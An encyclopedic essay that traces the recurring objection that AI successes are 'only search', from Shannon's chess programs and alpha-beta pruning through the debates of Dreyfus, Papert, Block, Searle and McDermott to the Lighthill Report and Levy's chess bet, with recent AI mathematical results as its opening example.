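# "It is only search": a recurring objection to artificial intelligence and its effect on how machine abilities are judged

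## What search is, and three things "it is only search" can mean

Since the 1950s, critics have objected that "it is only search" when a machine wins at a game, proves a theorem or works through a hard problem. They accept that the machine succeeded, but say it did so by trying many possibilities and keeping one that worked, without understanding anything. People have raised this objection to artificial intelligence (AI) systems from the first chess programs to the language models of 2026, and they have used it to make several different points.

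In a recent case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with the AI company Anthropic, announced in July 2026 that the Jacobian conjecture is false. The conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials. Roughly, it held that if such a map is reversible close to every point, then it is reversible as a whole. Using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, Alpöge had found three polynomials in three variables that meet the condition but send three different points to the same place. Anyone can check this by hand. On an IBM podcast, summarised in the company's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*, Olivia Buzek, who works on AI at IBM, said that a human could have solved the problem too: "It's just that the model tried more things."

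Buzek did not mean this as an insult, and a colleague on the same panel praised AI's ability to explore huge spaces of possibilities. Whether the remark diminishes the result depends on what "tried more things" involves.

### Trees, scores and pruning

In AI, search means generating candidate moves, steps or answers and choosing among them by testing or scoring them. The Computer History Museum explains the idea with a robot mouse in a maze. At each crossing the mouse can turn left, turn right or go straight on, so the maze has a "branching factor" of 3. After ten crossings there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible routes. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and trying every route is called brute force.

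A board game has the same structure, but with an opponent. The current position is the root of a "game tree", each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again. One move by one player is a ply. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) puts the average branching factor of chess at about 35, so the tree widens very fast.

The standard rule for choosing a move in such a tree is called minimax, and it assumes that each side chooses what is best for itself. It goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, whose *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gives a small example. White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions, each with a score that is high when White stands well. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the first.

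The scores come from an evaluation function, the part of the program that rates a position without looking further ahead. Shannon's sample version counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts a little for weak pawns and adds a little for mobility. He warned that such a formula works only in quiet positions. Midway through an exchange of queens, the score is meaningless because one side is a queen ahead only until the other recaptures.

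Minimax does not need to look at every position. Suppose White has established that the first move is worth +1, and the first reply to the second move scores −7. The other two replies no longer matter, because Black already has an answer that makes the second move worse than the first. The same may happen with the third move. With luck in the order of examination, White scores five positions instead of nine and reaches exactly the same decision. This shortcut is alpha-beta pruning. For a tree with $W$ moves at every position and a depth of $D$ plies, Marsland gives the best case, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved, as

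$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

final positions, where the brackets round $D/2$ up and down. With $W=3$ and $D=2$ the formula gives the five positions above.

The saving is large in chess. With 35 legal moves in each position and a depth of 8 plies (four moves by each side), full minimax scores 35⁸ positions, or about 2.25 trillion. At 200 million positions a second, the speed of IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, this would take a little over three hours per move. Ideal alpha-beta pruning reduces the number to 3,001,249 positions, which would take 0.015 seconds.

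"Ideal" means that the program always examines the best move first, which it could do only if it already knew the answer. Real programs come close. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) measured tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. At positions away from the bottom of the tree where one good enough move made searching the others unnecessary, the first move tried was good enough more than 90 percent of the time. Earlier chess programs surveyed in the paper had built trees between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum size. The programs ordered moves well partly by remembering results. They searched first to a shallow depth, stored the best moves, and tried those first when they searched deeper.

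None of this makes it possible to search a whole game of chess. Shannon estimated that a move by each side multiplies the possibilities by about 1,000 and that a typical game lasts 40 moves a side, which gives 10¹²⁰ variations. Ideal pruning would cut that to around 10⁶⁰, which would still take more than 10⁴⁴ years to search at Deep Blue's speed. So every strong chess program has to estimate, by scoring positions whose outcome it has not worked out, and nearly all also select.

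### Every move, or a chosen few

Shannon described two ways for a chess program to use its time. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. A type B program examines only the moves that look worthwhile, follows forcing lines such as checks and captures further than others, and stops at quiet positions. He preferred type B because his type A machine, even at a million positions a second, would need more than 16 minutes to look three moves ahead for each side, and would play weakly. He also cited the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess masters to think aloud. In the experiment Shannon reproduces, the master considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all.

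Type B depends on heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which moves to examine first or skip, such as "look at checks and captures first". Skipping moves is risky because a heuristic that drops unpromising moves will sometimes drop a brilliant sacrifice, whereas alpha-beta pruning discards only moves that provably cannot change the result. Marsland called heuristic pruning "error prone and dangerous". According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. Most later programs are closer to type A but use some selection.

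The worry is as old as the field, since Shannon himself complained that his method relied too much on "brute force". But the more knowledge a program has, the less it needs to search, and a program that searches usually contains a good deal of both. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of AI researchers. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), he described the evaluation function as a way of smuggling in human knowledge. One of his examples is Heuristic DENDRAL, a program that identified organic compounds by searching, but that relied mostly on chemical theory and measurements to do so. For one ether, the chemical formula allows 11,428,365 structures. The program's theory of chemical stability, together with data from a mass spectrometer, reduced these to 22,366, and a second measurement left one.

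### How later systems search

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree unevenly. One neural network, the policy network, proposes plausible moves directly from a position, and a second estimates who is winning. The program follows a promising line down the tree, adds a new position at the end, scores it, and passes the score back up to every move along the line. It gives more visits to moves that keep scoring well, but reserves some for moves it has hardly tried. After many thousands of rounds, it plays the move with the most visits. This is Shannon's type B, except that the heuristics come from training instead of being written by hand.

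Language models search in two main ways. One is to sample many separate answers to the same problem and have a verifier choose among them. A verifier is anything that can check an answer with little computation, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Researchers report the results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The second way is to search within a single long response. A reasoning model, trained to write long intermediate steps before its final answer, can try a step, detect that it leads nowhere, and go back to try another.

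The number of candidates may then be very small. AI Productivity reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went through 31 approaches to a problem of Donald Knuth's before it reached something useful. That is far fewer than 200 million a second, but each approach was an attempt at the whole problem. The total work can still be large. Anthropic reports that an unreleased Claude model produced 31 million tokens (fragments of words) over two sessions to obtain one new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function.

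Teams of models can also run searches in parallel. *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (2026) describes a search that disproved a conjecture about functions pieced together from polynomials. A coordinating model assigned some models to look for proofs, some to look for counterexamples and some to review arguments, and decided when to change direction. An attempt to prove a related result supplied the criterion that the counterexample had to meet. A process like this has no list of legal moves, so the models have to come up with candidates as well as test them. It is "search" only in a looser sense than alpha-beta is.

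The same phrase sometimes means looking things up. Shannon distinguished lookup from search in 1950, when he considered a machine with a "dictionary" giving the right move for every chess position, and dismissed it because there are about 10⁴³ positions. Lookup has come up again with the Erdős problems, more than 1,000 puzzles left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI tools helped get about 100 of them marked as solved within a few months, and Scientific American described most of that help as souped-up literature search. In at least two cases, though, a model built an original proof with little human input. "It only searched the literature" is a complaint about originality, and an earlier publication containing the answer would settle it. That complaint cannot apply to the Jacobian counterexample, because no earlier publication contained one.

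### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says "it is only search" may be making a claim about how the system works, which we call the mechanism claim. This is an engineering question, and the evidence is the program's code, a record of the candidates it generated, or an experiment that switches the search off and measures what ability remains. The answer is usually a matter of degree, because it depends on how many candidates the system examined and what selected them.

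The public evidence on the Jacobian counterexample is partial. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the map consists of three polynomials. A general polynomial of that size has 120 adjustable coefficients, while some 1,300 equations must hold at once. He concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find the map. That is good evidence against blind enumeration, but much weaker evidence against a search through a cleverly chosen family of maps. Tao's own account shows that such a family exists, built by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one.

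Other commentators had to guess how the counterexample was found. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) suggested a mixture of learned intuition and extensive computation. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki told The Next Web, for *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, that a search of this kind takes real insight. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, said it was not at all clear to him how Alpöge had found the example. He then reached one without AI, using only elementary mathematics, in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). So a short chain of ideas can lead to a counterexample. A full record of the model's run would help to settle whether the model found its example that way.

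The limit claim is a prediction that the system will fail at some task because it works by search. It is testable only if the task is specified. One clear success refutes it, and past failures support it only to the extent that people have seriously tried the task. Some limit claims are plainly right. Shannon's arithmetic rules out perfect chess by full enumeration. Marsland describes another limit, the "horizon effect", in which a program that looks a fixed number of plies ahead makes delaying moves that push a loss just past the depth it searches. In his example, the program gives up four pawns to "save" a queen that it will lose anyway.

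Michie's best illustration is a puzzle from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A program that tries out placements will face too many combinations to get through, certainly on a larger board. But the two missing corners have the same colour, and every domino covers one black square and one white, so the covering is impossible. The number of combinations is a real limit on searching over placements. A program that searches over proofs tries different candidates, and the colouring proof is only a few lines long. A limit claim therefore has to specify what the system is searching through, and critics often leave that out.

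The third reading is the status claim, that a success obtained by search does not count as intelligence or understanding. More wins will not refute it, because the speaker has already granted the wins. Shannon anticipated this when he wrote that skilful chess by machine would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Evidence bears on the status claim only after the speaker says what understanding requires. If it requires coping with a changed version of the problem, for example, an experiment can test for that. The speaker must also apply the criterion to people. De Groot's master searched through 44 positions, and few would say that he did not understand chess. If the objection is to the number of candidates, it should not rule out the work on Knuth's problem, which involved only 31 approaches.

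People can easily slide from one claim to another because the same four words express all three. For example, the Computer History Museum correctly says in its account of Deep Blue that the machine relied on fast brute-force search, and then says that this made it irrelevant to the larger project of general AI. The second statement is a limit claim, and it needs the further premise that such methods do not carry over to other problems. There were good reasons to accept that premise in 1997, but the speed of a chess machine does not establish it. The museum also says that chess programs became in a way "less intelligent" as computers got faster, which is a status claim about programs that were playing better every year.

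Zaruko's company blog post *Your AI Isn't Reasoning, It's Searching* describes a language model that proposes candidate solutions to a mathematical problem while a test that takes little compute rejects the bad ones, and compares this with AlphaGo. That is a fair description of the mechanism. The title also claims that a system that searches is not reasoning, but the mechanism is evidence for this only if one has already decided that searching and reasoning exclude each other.

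## The argument that search is not understanding, and the replies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus tried to show that searching and thinking are different activities, and his best-known evidence came from chess. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) quoted a transcript of a player thinking aloud. The player first remarks that one of his opponent's rooks has no defender, and only afterwards works out that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can check with his queen and capture the rook.

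Dreyfus called the first stage "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". He accepted that the second was search but thought the first was something else. He was arguing against the AI researchers Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who held that chess masters search throughout and use good heuristics to keep the search small.

### How the player found the rook

The player could hardly have found the rook by consciously checking each enemy piece and its possible defenders. He does not report doing so, and Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimate that a person considers well under 100 positions per move. The player still needed many of those to work out what to do about the rook. So if he did find it by checking pieces one by one, he did so unconsciously.

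Dreyfus argued against unconscious counting by considering two cases. If the unconscious process is fast and accurate, it should carry on until the best move occurs to the player, and he has no reason to stop at the rook and continue slowly by conscious effort. If the process is not good enough, he gains nothing by switching to a conscious version of it. Dreyfus concluded that zeroing in is a different process, in which cues from all over the board stay at the edge of awareness and make one area look promising or dangerous. He compared this to looking at a familiar house, whose front looks thicker than a facade because the viewer is dimly aware of the house behind it.

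The dilemma is incomplete, because two stages can both be search and still do different jobs if the first is quick and rough and the second is slow and careful. Chess programs that order their moves by a shallow search work this way. Dreyfus had a stronger argument when he said that nobody had evidence of unconscious counting. Newell and Simon had assumed it as the simplest hypothesis and then, in his view, treated the programs they had built on that assumption as evidence for it.

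Another of Dreyfus's examples does not depend on what thinking feels like. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described a program that planned its solutions to logic problems by ignoring minor details. To make this possible, they had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential. Dreyfus pointed out that they did the sorting themselves before the programming began, so people had already done the part that took insight when the program started to search.

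Dreyfus's conclusion about the limits of machines was more cautious than his tone. He allowed that computers might reach human results in their own way, and said that only experiments could show how far faster machines and clever heuristics would go. He took the recent slowdown only as a sign that "the boundary may be near". In chess, he expected that heuristics would always discard some winning combinations, so people could always win some games that machines could not. But he called this "only a practical objection", because a machine could in principle calculate the whole game.

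He supported a division of intelligent activity into four areas with an argument in principle about situations where nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but the result occasionally depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A machine could never finish checking every such possibility, and if it left some out, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered.

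### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), answered in a scathing memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He first objected to the use of introspection. How our minds seem to work does not show how a machine must work to get the same result, and it shows little about our own brains. A clear blue sky looks smooth, although the retina is a mosaic of separate cells. Similarly, a player may feel that he just noticed the rook, whatever his brain did beforehand.

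On this view, the feeling of simply noticing is not evidence for or against hidden search, so Simon's account of chess masters needs other support. Papert could accept this because his claim was about what machines can do and did not depend on people searching.

Papert's other main objection was that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm for the failure of all of them. He called this the "unthinkable fallacy", which means declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out. For example, Dreyfus repeatedly said that computers would take too long to search very long lists. Papert replied that this assumes the computer reads every item, as if a person had to read a whole telephone directory to find one number. Alphabetical order makes most of that reading unnecessary, and programmers had better methods still.

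He gave the same treatment to an argument about language. Dreyfus had written that each word's meaning depends on the context and the context depends on the words, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert offered two equations:

$$x + y = 101, \qquad x - y = 99$$

Neither unknown can be settled before the other, yet a schoolchild can work out that they are 100 and 1. Dreyfus had also said that a machine scanning the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the marks at their ends, would see the lines as equal. According to Papert, some real programs misjudged the lines in the same direction as people do. To recognise a line, a program has to examine the space around it, and what is there can cause errors.

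Papert also did the arithmetic for checkers, which Dreyfus had contrasted with chess. Dreyfus wrote that in checkers one can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Even with only five legal moves in each position, that makes 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion, which would take three years to examine at a million a second. A program can follow a long forced sequence to that depth, but it can do so in chess too. Exhaustive counting therefore could not be what made checkers programs good, so Dreyfus could no longer use it to explain why chess would be different.

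Papert replied to Dreyfus's horse race example that people also miss decisive facts. He argued that sometimes doing worse than some intelligent person is a very human failing, and that Dreyfus was comparing the machine with a person who never overlooks anything.

These replies rebut Dreyfus's reasons for believing in a limit, but they do not show that no limit exists. Papert said that ambiguity was a serious problem for programs that had to handle speech, images or text. On chess he had better evidence than any argument, because he had arranged a game in which a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT beat Dreyfus. But the program's win is not evidence about how people find undefended rooks.

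Dreyfus was right that good play needs some way to find promising moves without trying them all, but wrong to treat this as something only people could do. AlphaGo's policy network, which runs on a digital computer, does something at least roughly equivalent to what he called "zeroing in". However, researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside a network of this kind, so what looks like zeroing in may include some counting through moves.

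### A table with all the answers

Dreyfus looked for something that machines could not do. A different argument assumes that the machine can do everything asked of it. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) set out to refute the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

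People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list all the ones in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any one-hour test.

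His explanation is that the machine only echoes its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone watching either board would think he was brilliant, but he has shown no ability at chess.

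Block's argument is much narrower than "it is only search". His machine does go through a list, but this is the lookup that Shannon considered for chess, with all the judging of candidates done beforehand. Block thought that a machine equipped with general methods of learning and problem solving could have intelligence of its own, not just that of its designers. He also thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because they processed information differently from us. He concluded that at least one kind of process can produce sensible behaviour without intelligence. A critic who uses this argument against a chess program or a language model still has to show that the program resembles Block's lookup table.

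### Why nobody could build the table

The obvious reply is the combinatorial explosion. Block considered it himself, using the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of these make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned the problem round and calculated how long a test such a machine could pass. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. Every extra bit doubles the number of conversations the machine must be ready for. A store of $N$ bits therefore lasts at most

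$$t = \frac{\log_2 N}{16.7}$$

seconds. Doubling the size of the store adds only 0.06 seconds. With a store as big as the universe, holding one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the machine could last about 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add just over half a second. Signals also need time to cross the store, and allowing for this cuts the limit to 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius with a more realistic density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber described a test that short as "no Turing Test at all".

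This does not rescue the definition Block was attacking. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so he needed only a logically possible machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, locates the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner workings.

But Shieber's arithmetic does change what we can infer from the good behaviour of a machine that someone has built. If a program on ordinary hardware talks sensibly for an hour about whatever strangers bring up, it cannot be reading its replies from a complete table, so it must be producing them by a process that covers vastly more cases than the program stores. Similarly, no chess program can search the whole game, so one that wins must somehow be selecting what to search.

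This leaves open where the selection came from and how good it is. In the logic program that Dreyfus discussed, people had supplied the important part. Block described a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about 200 lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block suspected that a modest table combined with such tricks might do as well in the test as most people, who would get bored and stop listening. Shieber's calculation covers only pure tables, so it does not rule out a hybrid.

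It also does not follow that selection is understanding. Newell and Simon came close to equating the two when they wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. Block answered that "avert" could mean two things. If it means putting the explosion off for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also work only on problems short enough to manage. He also imagined a computer that predicts what a philosopher will type by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. Block thought this computer would be doing physics rather than philosophy, even though its calculation involves no exploding search.

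The first horn of his dilemma looks weaker after Shieber's calculation, since a pure table cannot put off the explosion for even a minute. His particle computer is harder to answer. It suggests that avoiding the explosion is at most part of what intelligence requires, although someone who thinks the simulated philosopher really is thinking will reject the example.

### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle made the purest form of the status claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook for matching symbols with other symbols. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of it, and he concluded that a computer running the same program would understand nothing either. The best-known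 reply is that the whole system, including the rulebook and notes, understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, work entirely in his head, and still understand no Chinese. His critics can insist that a second system inside him would then understand it. No test of the answers could settle the matter, because he has stipulated that they are perfect. The argument applies to any program, including one that does not search.

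### Blind steps

After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, many commentators said that it had shown no intelligence because it searched "blindly" through millions of move sequences. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, thought this was a bad argument for a true conclusion. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he argued that an explanation of intelligence has to end in steps that are not intelligent, because an explanation that relies on a smaller intelligent part leaves that part unexplained. The steps in any intelligent system will therefore look blind once we can see them, as a single neuron's operations do, so we cannot infer from blind steps that a system is unintelligent.

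When people told McDermott that grandmasters do not examine 200 million sequences a second, he would ask how they knew. Usually they were relying on what grandmasters are aware of doing. He tended to agree about the number, but he thought that whatever grandmasters do would look just as mechanical if a computer did it. Suppose that much of their skill comes from comparing the current position with 10,000 positions they have studied. We call it insight when the right one "just occurs" to a grandmaster, but when a computer goes through the 10,000 one by one, we see how it works and are no longer impressed. McDermott argued that if the results are essentially the same, either both are intelligent or neither is.

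The first part of this argument is convincing. Mindless steps do not prove that the whole is mindless, since the same reasoning would make brains mindless too. But this gives no positive reason to call Deep Blue intelligent, because a pocket calculator is also made of blind steps. McDermott's remark about equal results makes a stronger claim, which Block denied. Block's table gives the same results as an intelligent person, and he says that it has no intelligence at all.

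McDermott (2013) took up the table many years later in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He imagined that scientists had written a program that models a human mind. Programmers often make software faster by working out answers in advance, and an automatic tool could in principle convert the whole program into a table covering every possible hour of conversation. No team of clever people would have written the replies. McDermott argued that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too, so we cannot simply dismiss the table as unintelligent.

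This weakens Block's toaster remark, which gets much of its appeal from the picture of programmers writing all the jokes, but it does not clearly defeat him. One could say that any thinking happened while the tool filled in the table, and that the finished table only plays it back. The argument also works only for someone who accepts that a program could have mental states, which Searle did not.

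### Is narrowness a better objection?

McDermott had his own reason for denying that Deep Blue was intelligent. It could win at chess, but it could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He thought the essence of intelligence was breadth, the ability to respond creatively to many kinds of situation. He considered Deep Blue at most a "little bit" intelligent, because it knew a great deal about one very small area.

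Narrowness is a much better objection than search for predicting what a machine will fail at. Anyone can test for it by setting particular tasks, without knowing how the machine works. It also comes in degrees. It is distinct from search, though people in 1997 could easily confuse the two because the famous search programs of the time were also narrow. An adding machine is even narrower than Deep Blue, and it does not search. A general-purpose language model can search by sampling many attempts at a proof, and then discuss chess. If the real complaint about Deep Blue was its narrowness, then its use of search was irrelevant.

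The objection that programs are too narrow has its own weakness, which Papert had described almost thirty years earlier. He agreed that a program that does one thing well is more like an "idiot savant" than an intelligent person. But he noticed that critics could keep adding conditions. If a machine plays good chess, they can say that it was programmed and did not learn. If it learns, they can object that it learned under artificial conditions and not from ordinary conversation. Narrowness is a fair test only if the critic says beforehand how much breadth is enough. Papert thought breadth would take more knowledge than one programmer could give to one computer in the 1960s, which would explain why the early programs were narrow without faulting their methods.

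Block's table also shows that breadth is not a complete answer, because the table could talk about anything for an hour. But nobody can build the table. As tasks become more varied and conversations longer, stored answers explain less of what a real machine of limited size can do. Breadth is therefore good evidence of a general method, though it could never be a definition of intelligence.

### What each argument lets someone predict

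Someone persuaded by Dreyfus in 1965 could reasonably expect programs to stall wherever there were too many candidates to count and nobody had found a good way to choose among them. That forecast stops applying to a program once someone gives that program a good way to choose, and the chess player's report about the rook doesn't indicate how long this will take.

Block's argument is useful to anyone who suspects that a system has memorised its answers. Such a system should do well on familiar questions and much worse on new or altered ones. If a system does equally well on both, memorised answers do not explain its success. The argument gives no reason to expect a system that generates and tests its own candidates to fail at any particular task.

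Searle's argument implies nothing about how well programs will perform. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind, and two people who disagree completely about the Chinese room should make the same predictions about what next year's programs will be able to do.

McDermott's point about blind steps is no basis for a forecast either. The year before Deep Blue won, he told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players, and he admitted that he had been wrong. His point about narrowness does support a prediction, that Deep Blue would fail at practically everything except chess. Saying the same of a later machine would require testing it on other tasks, because we can't tell how many things a machine can do just from knowing that it searches.

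## What the objection predicted from 1957 to 2016, and what happened

In a talk in November 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about what programs are like.

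By 1967 the predictions about chess, theorems and psychology had failed. Psychologists had adopted computer models, but most of their theories took other forms. The music prediction is hard to judge because Simon did not say which critics had to agree, or how many.

Simon thought that people solve problems by using heuristics to keep the search small, and that a computer with the right heuristics could do the same. He wrote a chess program on this plan with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, and in 1958 they announced that existing programs needed only "moderate extrapolation" to fulfil predictions like his. According to Dreyfus, the program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in October 1960. A digital computer did beat the world champion in 1997, as Simon had predicted, but thirty years after his deadline. He was also largely wrong about how it would win, because it examined far more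 positions than he had thought necessary.

People could easily overestimate how close success was. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a program by Herbert Gelernter for finding what he thought was a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the proof went back to Pappus, around AD 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so in 1963.

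### Dreyfus's forecast for chess and go

Dreyfus made his own forecasts in 1965, sorting intelligent activities by how far a digital computer could go with them. He expected computers to do well at rote association and at games and problems simple enough to calculate, among which he counted nim and checkers. He called everyday activity without fixed rules, including understanding a language and recognising varied or distorted patterns, "totally intractable". He placed chess and go among the formal systems too large to work through, which he considered "amenable to only a small extent". Significant progress on these systems or on everyday activity would, he thought, require a completely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing example.

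Dreyfus's argument about chess concerned the evaluation function. A program has to determine whether a piece is in danger, which depends on what defends it, whether capturing it would expose a king, who is ahead, and how far the game has gone. A more refined definition of danger must include more of the position, and eventually factors such as the chance of a forced mate, which the programmer can define only by referring to danger again. He concluded that a program could avoid circular definitions only by using crude ones, which would make it play crudely.

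Chess programmers dealt with this by accepting fairly crude definitions and searching deeper. If a position looks safe but loses a rook three moves later, a program that looks four moves ahead will find the loss, however poor its definition of danger. Dreyfus knew programs could look ahead, but he thought exponential growth in the number of positions would stop them from looking far enough.

His description of what chess and go require was much better than his forecast. He wrote that the right procedure for such games was "global intuition and detailed counting out", which is a fair summary of how AlphaGo plays. But he was wrong to forecast that game playing and pattern recognition would need a different kind of machine from the digital computer. AlphaGo and Deep Blue both ran on digital computers, and so did the neural networks that were recognising faces and handwriting well before 2016.

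Some of Dreyfus's other claims held up better. He said checkers was within reach of computers, and it was. He also suggested that a chess player who chose the promising lines and left the counting to a machine would be a "formidable opponent", and in 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind, with a computer on each side. Dreyfus noticed that programs without heuristics had equalled or beaten programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two. He took this as evidence against Simon, but it was an early sign of how computers would come to win at chess.

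### Lighthill and the British funders

The objection had its largest practical effect in Britain. The Science Research Council, the country's main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months on his survey, which the Council published with comments by Sutherland and other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

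Lighthill found that most people in the field were disappointed with its first 25 years, and he named one general cause, "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion quickly cancelled out any gain from faster computers. Programs such as Heuristic DENDRAL succeeded because people had given them a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject. He saw chess the same way. The best programs had reached the level of a good English club player, and he thought their intelligence came from the people who had written the evaluation function, while the computer supplied speed and reliability.

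This was a diagnosis of existing programs, whereas Lighthill's forecasts were about general systems. He reported, and clearly shared, the view that nobody would build a highly general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the 20th century. That forecast was correct, unlike the suggestion some scientists had sent him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He sensibly made no forecasts beyond 2000, because he considered that period too uncertain to mention.

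Lighthill's predictions about particular tasks were less accurate. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on cheques. The networks had used examples to learn the knowledge he thought essential, without programmers writing it down.

McCarthy (1974), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics in theorem proving. He also corrected Lighthill on chess. Early programmers had assumed that the evaluation function mattered most, but experiments showed that when a program went wrong, it had usually failed to examine the right line of play rather than misjudged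 the position at the end of a line.

But the two men largely agreed about what would happen next in chess. McCarthy also doubted that better tree search would be enough for master play, which he thought probably required an easy and flexible way to give programs general patterns. For go, he said, a program would certainly need to divide a position into parts, analyse them separately and combine the results. So one of AI's founders shared its critics' doubt about search, even while defending the field.

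The survey's effect on funding makes its forecast harder to judge. According to an overview published with the report, it caused a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade. The next large British effort began only after a meeting in 1982. Lighthill had forecast that the general research he criticised, which he called "building robots", would lose prestige and then money, and in Britain it did, partly because he had said it would. The shortage of money is no evidence against the psychologist Stuart Sutherland's reply, in the same volume, that this research had its own aim of finding out which mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour.

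### Levy's bet and Berliner's thesis

In 1968 David Levy, an International Master of chess, bet McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying that until 1977 no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile. In August 1978 he played the strongest program of the time, Chess 4.7 from Northwestern University. The Chess Programming Wiki records that he drew the first game, won the next two and lost the fourth. He won the match 3.5 to 1.5 and so won the bet.

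Levy had forecast a result by a date, and had not said that machines could never do it. He did not need a theory of chess or of machines to be right. He beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984, but in December 1989 he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue. He lost partly because he was out of practice. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* notes that he had not played seriously for more than ten years. Bookmakers had still made him the strong favourite.

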